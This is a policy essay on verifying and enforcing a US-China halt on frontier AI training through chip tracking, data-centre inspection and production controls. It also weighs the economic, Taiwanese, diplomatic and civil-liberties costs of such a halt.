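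The main argument for moving faster is that agreements break down. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. But New START and its predecessor limited those weapons for most of three decades, about as long as many supporters of a halt want it to last.

Plan A would require companies to publish their ideas so that outsiders could judge how dangerous their work was, whereas the draft treaty would forbid much of that work. A critic in the same discussion argued that free publication was what had made AI advance so fast. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, and that Plan A does try to slow research on methods. Another problem with secrecy is that if officials from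 both countries were stationed in each other's laboratories and someone there discovered a very efficient method, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret.

### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying an agreement. They think governments could already track new chips and control the ones they know about. Finding hidden chips is much harder, and gets harder as dangerous training needs fewer chips.

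Production is the easiest stage to watch, because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and memory makers matter. Inspectors could follow each chip from the fab through testing and packaging to a data centre, and compare records along the way. If a packaging plant receives 500,000 memory stacks for a processor that uses five, it should ship 100,000 processors. If it ships only 90,000, inspectors can ask to see 50,000 spoiled stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, and that governments could stop production entirely if tracking failed.

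But the inspectors would need access to sensitive sites. Americans would have to enter SMIC's and CXMT's fabs, where they would learn which machines the companies use and how well those machines work. Chinese inspectors would have to enter TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Taiwan's government might well refuse them, or accept only inspectors from other countries.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world stock of 20.2 million chips already sold, measured in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of these to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving roughly a million untraced.

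However, knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch AI has located sites with only about 15% of the world's chips, although it looked for just the largest sites. A government could find many more by requiring companies to declare their data centres and punishing those that didn't.

Satellite images are good for finding large undeclared data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which stand out on a fairly small building. One program for spotting data centres in these images found all those above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

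Electricity records have the same weakness. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors could visit every one. But 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100s use. Many ordinary businesses also draw that much.

These figures assume nobody is trying to hide. A government could put chips in a military base with its own power supply, and Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Spies and whistleblowers would then matter most, since a large site needs builders, electricians and engineers who might talk. But a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would take a terrible risk, so whistleblowing would probably work better against companies than against the Chinese government.

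### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the simplest way to verify a halt is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off. But both plans let people keep using AI, so inspectors would have to tell ordinary use from forbidden training.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips. The ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. The table lists some of these ratings alongside other projects under way.

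| Check | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Billing records and electricity meters | Companies already keep them for other purposes |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | About 95% accurate when the operator cooperates, but largely untested against cheating |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | One firm is building a pilot on a single rack |
| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | No working prototype |
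| Mathematical proof of how a model was trained | Needs more research |

Ansari notes that H100s already have counters that record how many operations they perform. Nvidia built them for debugging, however, and an owner could interfere with them. One proposed replacement would put 10,000 tiny locks on each chip to stop it working when its licence ran out. Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them together would use less than half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. But chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and replacing enough of the older chips would take another four years, so most chips would lack the locks for the next five and a half to eight years.

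Equipment outside the chips could be ready sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a tap on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of everything that passes. Auditors later choose some of the traffic at random, and the operator has to produce the original data. If anyone has altered that data, its fingerprint won't match the one the tap computed.

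Auditors can then repeat the calculation on another computer to see whether an approved model gives the same answer. They need to check surprisingly little. If a cheater uses 1% of the traffic to carry results from a secret training run, and auditors check 500 random pieces, the chance that they miss all of the cheating is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%.$$

This works only if the taps cover every connection. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the hardware firm's pilot, which combines taps and repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A rack is one cabinet of chips, and a large data centre has thousands of racks. Hidden data could also stay in a machine's memory between checks. In one early test, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

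Inspectors could also slow the connections between racks. A rack that answers users' questions needs to send only a few megabytes a second, but during training it must share changes to the whole model. For a model with a trillion internal numbers, at one byte each, these changes take up a terabyte. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, sending them takes

$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{7}} = 10^5\ \text{seconds} \approx 28\ \text{hours}$$

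for each training step, instead of seconds. Better methods would weaken the limit, though. The developers of a model called Covenant-72B compressed its changes 146-fold and sent them only every 30 steps. If this worked for a trillion-number model, the limit would make training about ten times slower, which is useful but not enough on its own.

Astral Codex Ten says the technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. That seems possible for a first version with taps and inspectors, but not for locks inside the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that had not yet been built, and calls for critics to look for flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, say the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification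 would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Military equipment would be much harder to check than data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) expects severe political resistance to inspecting AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because inspectors would see how the weapons work. A halt on large training runs could exclude those devices, since frontier models are trained in data centres.

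### If 1.5% of the chips escape

Plan A's figure of 98.5% sounds reassuring, but 1.5% of 20.2 million is

$$0.015 \times 20{,}200{,}000 = 303{,}000\ \text{H100s}.$$

The table shows what different numbers of hidden chips could do if they all worked together at 40% of their rated speed. The smallest share, 0.1%, is a very optimistic target for Plan A, and 5% is roughly the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

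| Share hidden | H100-equivalents | Time to reach the treaty's $10^{24}$ FLOP limit | Time to match the largest run of 2025 | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 1.4 days | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| 1.5% | 303,000 | About 2 hours | 6 to 7 weeks | 15 months |
| 5% | 1 million | About 40 minutes | 2 weeks | 4 to 5 months |

So even 1.5% is enough for serious cheating. If the stock has grown to 52 million by the end of 2026, as estimated earlier, 1.5% of it is 780,000, enough to finish the larger run in six months. The cheater would still have to power and hide the chips. 303,000 H100s need about 300 megawatts, at about 1 kilowatt each including the rest of the equipment. A single site that size would be hard to hide, so the cheater would probably split the chips up, perhaps among 300 sites of 1,000, which would slow training and give hundreds of people a chance to expose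 the cheating.

Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling suggest that 98.5% is optimistic. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock, and its lowest is nearly 1.5%. Those chips are hidden from the US but not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could probably find most of them if it wanted to. The US would have the least evidence of its own about these chips, so it would rely heavily on China's honesty.

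The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, when AI improves itself very quickly, mainly because hidden projects would have far fewer chips than legal ones. The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million. Scher and colleagues think the number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total. The share is a reasonable measure if the main fear is that China will overtake the US, but if the fear is that anyone at all will build an uncontrollable AI, 303,000 chips are equally dangerous whether the world has 20 million or 200 million.

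A halt also makes a hidden cluster more valuable. Under Plan A, a cheater competes with legal projects that have hundreds of times as many chips. Under the draft treaty, legal projects could not train large models, so a cheater who avoided detection would take the lead by continuing to train them.

### Uranium enrichment as a model

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with a similar problem. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can make either, just as the same chips can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts the uranium that enters and leaves a plant, seals equipment and installs cameras. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI chips, which is that inspectors can detect tampering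 even if the hardware can't prevent it.

Enriching uranium to 4% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach bomb grade, so a country with a permitted enrichment plant can be close to a bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and stock of enriched uranium so that making enough material for one bomb would take about a year. Limits on chips could likewise give other countries time to react if a country left a treaty. But a country with a million H100s in declared data centres could match the largest training run of 2025 in two weeks, so the limits would have to be very low or the chips would need locks.

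Uranium also leaves traces that inspectors can find by swabbing surfaces, sometimes years later, whereas a calculation leaves no such residue. A trained model can be copied endlessly, and the computing power needed for a given model shrinks every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Relatively few countries enrich uranium, while companies all over the world own AI chips.

Nuclear inspectors also missed Iraq's secret bomb programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, but the programme was elsewhere. After the war, the agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites in countries that accepted those powers. The nuclear system can survive an occasional failure like this because a new nuclear state usually faces others that can deter it. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on superintelligence couldn't survive even one such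 failure.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty offers a better precedent for inspecting fabs. For thirteen years from 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They could examine any vehicle leaving the factory that was big enough to hold a banned missile. Rivals will therefore sometimes accept permanent inspectors at their most sensitive factories. But wafers are much easier to smuggle out than missiles, since one person can carry a box of 25 holding about 1,250 good H100 dies. Inspectors would have to work inside the fab and also track the memory chips used with those dies.

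### Would the two governments want it?

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the hardest questions are about power. The US and China might both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American methods and time to catch up, but Washington would probably reject it for the same reason. Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment.

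Supporters of a joint halt have a fairly good case that China might agree to one. Astral Codex Ten says that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and that its leaders also worry about disruption and loss of control. But the post's scenario assumes that the US makes wise decisions. The post defends this assumption by saying that a crisis may force governments to act, and they will then need a ready plan. That is a good reason to work out the details now, but it doesn't show that an American president would accept a tie.

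In the earlier calculation about chip controls, racing was worth 56 to America and 14 to China, so America wouldn't sign a halt worth 40 to each, however good the inspections were. But both would do better by signing a halt worth 60 to America and 20 to China, provided America is at least 93% sure that China will comply and China is at least 70% sure that America will.

Friedman is right that inspections can't save a deal whose terms one country dislikes. But without good inspections, even acceptable terms may fail, because neither country could be sure enough that the other was complying. In this example the leader needs more certainty, since it has more to lose if the other cheats. China could also sign just to slow America down while continuing in secret, so searching for hidden chips matters more than how well the terms are designed. Some Americans would object to the inspections because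 the same tools could be used for surveillance.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the meeting ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents.

The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments, and China's statement calls it an AI dialogue. Both governments describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which commits neither country to limit anything.

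Bessent wanted the incident line to let each country quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026; Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China gives up little by taking this position as long as Trump refuses, so it doesn't prove that China would accept inspectors.

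Bessent reported the most specific result, saying afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither country has explained how this would work. The promise is also one of the hardest to check, since an inspector would need to see inside weapons and command systems.

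None of this limits training or chip production, and neither government has agreed to declare its data centres or admit inspectors. Steps like these can take a long time, as they did in the Cold War. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963. That August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and each could largely check the other's compliance from outside its territory. They didn't agree to put inspectors at each other's missile factories until 1987. For AI, an early step might be for both countries to declare every data centre above 10 megawatts, so that each could check the other's list against its own satellite images.

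## Costs and dangers of closing the supply

A halt would do some harm even if every country obeyed it, and the amount of harm would depend on what governments stopped. In 2025 TSMC earned about 74% of its revenue from processes of 7 nm and below, but less than a fifth from processors for AI data centres. Closing its advanced fabs would therefore remove about three dollars' worth of other chips for every dollar's worth of AI chips.

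### Phones, cars and hospitals

TSMC's advanced fabs make the processors for iPhones, most high-end Android phones, and many PCs, servers and game consoles. They also make some of the programmable chips in ultrasound scanners and factory cameras. Most medical and industrial equipment and most car electronics run on older chips from other fabs.

Krueger argues that phones and laptops have barely improved lately, so consumers would lose little except AI if a decade of progress in chips were undone. He is roughly right about the devices, since a phone from 2016 could show maps and play videos. But the fabs that make chips of that era's design are already filling other orders and couldn't suddenly make enough for more than a billion phones a year. In 2021, a shortage of mostly cheap, older chips kept carmakers from building about 7.7 million cars, according to the consultancy AlixPartners. If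 the advanced fabs closed, phone makers would compete with carmakers for the same production lines.

Stopping ASML could do wider damage than stopping TSMC's AI orders, because chipmakers use ASML's DUV machines to make everything from car microcontrollers to some AI processors (Tom's Hardware, *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*).

A ban on AI chips alone might help ordinary buyers. In December 2025 the memory maker Micron announced that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply more memory to AI data centres. *Nvidia might be about to cut GPU supply in a major way* (Allan, 2026) reported a rumour that Nvidia would soon supply 20% to 30% fewer graphics cards. If nobody could make AI processors, memory makers would have spare capacity, and phones and PCs would probably get cheaper. But governments would first have to define "AI chip" precisely.

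### Where to draw the line

Phones are easy to exclude from a limit on AI chips. The H100 scores 15,800 on the performance measure in the American export rules, while the AI section of a recent iPhone processor scores about 280.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed to Plan A, considers in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* whether someone could train a dangerous model on a huge number of phones. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. Even the Chinese government couldn't arrange that in secret.

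Gaming cards are much harder to classify, because the same kind of processor can render a game or train an AI model. Whenever the US has set a limit, Nvidia has designed a chip for China that falls just below it.

| Chip | Limit | The chip's figure |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D gaming card | Score of 4,800 | About 4,700 |
| H20 data centre chip | Score of 2,400 for a chip of its size | 2,368 |
| RTX 5090D gaming card | Score of 4,800 | 4,750 |
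| RTX 5090D V2 gaming card | Memory speed of 1,400 gigabytes a second | 1,344 |

The limit on memory speed reportedly dates from April 2025. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* reported that Nvidia then had to stop selling the 5090D in China. That August, Nvidia replaced the card with the V2, which has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a narrower connection to that memory, according to Digital Citizen's *China reportedly blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2*.

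Chinese AI companies bought the V2 and installed it in racks to train and run models. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* reports that China stopped granting import permits for the card in May 2026. Beijing was telling its largest AI companies to buy Chinese processors instead. Both governments now treat a gaming card as AI hardware, though for opposite reasons. By the American performance score, between three and four V2s equal one H100. A large cluster of V2s would perform worse than that ratio, because gaming cards have little memory and no fast direct links to one another.

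Other definitions have problems too:

- A ban on processors with HBM would spare phones and gaming cards, but it would miss half of the AI processors that Huawei is making in 2026.
- A limit on transistors would catch the wrong products. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion, more than the H100.
- A score limit of 1,000 would leave a wide margin above phones, but it would ban nearly every new desktop gaming card.
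- An exemption for gaming cards, like the one that TweakTown's *NVIDIA responds to new US government restrictions on artificial intelligence* reported in an earlier set of American rules, would please gamers and give AI companies an obvious substitute.

Owners can also change a card after they buy it. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards of banned chips and modify them by hand. Some Chinese workshops sell RTX 4090s with twice the original memory. Plan A suggests redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it made some gaming cards slow at mining cryptocurrency. But within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the restriction on one model, and by the following year miners had found their own way to bypass it.

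Limiting how many chips a buyer can combine, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does, would probably work better. Its threshold of 16 H100s equals about 53 of the V2 cards ($16 \times 15{,}800 / 4{,}750$). An animation studio with 60 of these cards would have to register, but a gamer with one wouldn't. Officials would still need to stop companies from spreading their cards among front companies, and to keep the rules up to date. US restrictions already have gaps. The US blacklisted the Singaporean company Megaspeed in November 2026, but the restriction may not cover lower-performance chips, according to Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

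### Who would lose money

TSMC took in about $122 billion in 2025, including about $22 billion from AI processors. It expected its AI processor revenue to grow by more than half each year, which would bring it to about $34 billion in 2026. A ban on AI chips would cost TSMC that $34 billion, while closing every production line at 7 nm and below would cost it $90 billion even at 2025 sales levels.

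ASML doesn't publish a figure for AI, but its customers are ordering more machines largely because they expect AI to keep growing. If governments banned AI chips, ASML would keep its service business and its sales of machines for making phone chips and ordinary memory, but it would lose much of its growth. If they banned EUV sales, it would lose about two-thirds of its order backlog, based on figures for the end of 2025.

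Nvidia would lose far more than either. In May 2026 it forecast revenue of $91 billion for a single quarter, as The Next Web reported, and most of its revenue comes from AI. A year at that rate comes to $364 billion, over ten times what TSMC would lose from the same ban. Much of the loss would fall on ordinary savers, because index funds and pension funds hold a lot of Nvidia's shares. Lenders would also lose money if they had financed data centres that never received their chips. Companies that already owned chips might do very well, since customers would have few other suppliers.

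The cost of compensation would depend heavily on what governments chose to pay for. Nvidia was worth over $5 trillion in October 2025, TSMC about $1.5 trillion at the end of that year and ASML $700 billion in June 2026. Buying all three at those prices would cost more than $7 trillion, about as much as the US federal government spends in a year. But governments wouldn't need to buy TSMC's phone-chip business, and the share prices include future AI profits that a halt would rule out. If governments also retired the existing chips, as Krueger wants, compensating the owners for 52 million H100-equivalents would cost over $900 billion at the server prices in the Supermicro case.

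Governments that shut down industries have often paid the owners much less than they wanted. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay its power companies about €2.4 billion for closing nuclear plants early. The US paid brewers and distillers nothing when it banned alcohol in 1920. If chip companies were paid nothing, they would fight the halt much harder.

Stopping chip production would also hurt people who use AI. With no new chips and growing demand, renting computing power would probably become more expensive, at least until better software made up for the shortage. Hospitals and universities could be outbid by advertisers. Alexander expects Plan A's rules to raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. These figures don't apply to a production stop, because Plan A lets the fabs keep working.

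### Taiwan's protection

Taiwanese politicians often call the chip industry a "silicon shield". Both the US and China need TSMC's chips, which gives the US a reason to defend the island and China a reason not to attack it. A halt could weaken this shield, and some Taiwanese already fear losing it because of TSMC's foreign factories.

The shield would mostly survive a ban on AI chips, since TSMC would still make most of the world's advanced phone and computer processors. Chips also explain less of the conflict than people sometimes assume. The Chinese Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and the US sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996, when TSMC was nine years old and the world did not yet depend on it. But a US president who judges allies by what they supply might care a good deal about TSMC.

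A halt might also remove a reason for war. China couldn't easily capture TSMC as a working business, because the fabs need foreign parts, foreign software and thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to help. But it could cut off the US supply of TSMC's chips by destroying the fabs or blockading the island, and this would look more attractive if Chinese leaders came to believe that TSMC's AI chips would let America dominate them. A joint halt would remove that motive, which grows stronger under controls that keep the chips from China while American companies go on buying them.

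Taiwan would still lose a great deal. Its economy grew by more than 8% in 2025, largely because of AI-related exports, and the taxes from that growth help pay for its defence. Many Taiwanese would also object if Washington and Beijing decided the future of their biggest company without them. Taiwan's government would probably want security guarantees as well as money, and China would be reluctant to sign an agreement that included such guarantees.

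A war or blockade could stop TSMC even without an agreement to limit chip production. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. Natural gas generates almost half of its electricity, and the island stores only enough gas for about 11 days, so a blockade might shut the fabs within weeks. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much.

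Such a stop would slow AI, but it would be much worse than a planned halt. Makers of phones, cars and servers would run short of chips along with AI companies. Samsung, Intel and SMIC would keep making chips, companies would keep training models in existing data centres without inspectors, and every large country would rush to build its own fabs. After the crisis, there might be too many suppliers for anyone to control the supply chain.

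### Rare earths and other retaliation

Governments are most likely to retaliate when controls single them out. In November 2026, China threatened "countermeasures" against new American limits on exporting and renting out AI chips (Ferreira, 2026, *China threatens "countermeasures" on the face of new AI GPU rental*).

China's best weapon is its control of rare earths, which go into the magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. In 2025 a shortage of these magnets closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week. That October China announced a rule much like the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. A $180 million EUV machine would need a licence if it contained $180,000 worth. Officials would review case by case any sales connected with chips of 14 nm and below. China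 suspended the rule for a year as part of its truce with Washington.

Tom's Hardware reported that the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had suggested that Europe retaliate by restricting DUV machines if China cut off rare earths. This would hurt ASML badly, since China provided 42% of its machine sales in the third quarter of 2025. It would hurt Chinese fabs too, because neither Canon nor Nikon could easily replace ASML.

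Retaliation matters less for a joint halt than these examples suggest. China would have no reason to punish other countries for an agreement it had signed, and cutting off ASML's magnets would only help stop chip production. The danger is greatest for a country that acts early and alone. If the Netherlands cut off China's supply of DUV machines, China could withhold magnets from European carmakers, which have nothing to do with AI.

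### Who would control the computing power

Some critics fear that a body powerful enough to control the world's AI chips could become tyrannical. They reject the comparison with uranium, which inspectors can follow to a power station without watching what people do with the electricity. An AI chip can do thousands of different jobs, so someone has to look at the work to tell whether it is forbidden. A later government could use the same powers against its opponents, perhaps permanently.

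Alexander thinks this is greatly exaggerated. He compares Plan A's rules for chip factories, buyers and data centres with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register, guard their stock and record sales. Doctors and patients find these rules irritating, but few people consider them a threat to democracy, and a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. He guesses that the chip industry, now regulated about as strictly as the average American industry, would move to about the 95th percentile under Plan A.

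The comparison with pharmacies works well for registering factories and inspecting data centres. It works less well for Plan A's proposal to eventually let either the US or China halt the chips in any data centre, because no foreign government can remotely destroy a pharmacy's stock. The power to halt chips would deter cheating, but a government could also use it to pressure a country in an unrelated dispute. GamersNexus reported that Chinese regulators have already demanded to know whether American graphics chips contain hidden controls.

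Alexander also says that the Trump administration imposed several similar rules in January 2026, including checks on buyers' identities and laboratory tests of chips, and that hardly anyone complained. He is right that the outrage can be selective, but Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes these rules as conditions for licences to sell chips to China. A company that buys chips for its own data centre in Texas doesn't have to meet them, but it would face inspections under Plan A. Congress may soon go further. The proposed Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced AI processors to prevent smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

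Alexander admits that Plan A involves one real loss of freedom. After 2030, it would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download. In exchange, companies would have to publish their methods, and smaller countries would get a share of the computing power, so that no single company or government controlled AI. He worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the other measures.

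Leaving AI unrestricted could also concentrate power. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warns that power may become concentrated among those who supply the models, chips and data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse their treaty's powers, but argue that without the treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control between countries and public reporting as safeguards. The strength of their argument depends on how soon one expects superintelligence, because the treaty would create these powers immediately to prevent a tyranny that is still only a forecast.

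Stopping chip production wouldn't by itself spread control of AI more widely. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, and nobody could build a rival to them if no new chips were for sale. Governments would also have to set rules for who could use the existing chips and at what price.

### Would waiting require more surveillance?

Krueger warns that governments that wait too long may end up watching everyone. The treaty's threshold of 16 H100s shows how quickly this could happen. An RTX 5090, the full version of the gaming card, has about 0.42 times the H100's score. If the threshold fell by two-thirds a year to keep pace with better methods, it would reach a single card after

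$$\frac{\ln(16/0.42)}{\ln 3} \approx 3.3\ \text{years}.$$

In practice one card would take far too long to train a large model, but rules that now affect only data centres could reach people's homes within a few years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty's limits on research would affect far fewer people, but those people would lose the freedom to publish and perhaps to study certain questions.

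Krueger's own plan doesn't fully avoid this problem. Removing the AI chips would gain time, but gaming cards would remain, and researchers could keep finding methods that needed less computing power. The plan would put off mass surveillance for longer than waiting would, but it wouldn't prevent it permanently unless governments also restricted some research or gaming cards.

### If governments used force

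If an agreement failed, a country that feared a rival's AI might attack that rival's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation from spying and sabotage to cyberattacks and then missiles. They hope that fear of such attacks would deter every country from racing for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would let members disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort and would require other members at least not to impede reasonable measures.

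Attacks on nuclear sites have had mixed results. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. But after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger programme in secret. Data centres are easy to hit. In the spring of 2026, drones damaged Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war with Iran. A model is much harder to destroy, because its owner can keep copies elsewhere. And attacking a large American or Chinese data centre would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

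A production stop could make such attacks more tempting. Today a company that lost a cluster of 100,000 chips could replace it within months if chipmakers gave its order priority. After a stop it couldn't replace the cluster, so a single strike would set a rival back for years. Governments might protect their chips by spreading them among small or secret sites, which would make it harder for inspectors to check that they were keeping the agreement.
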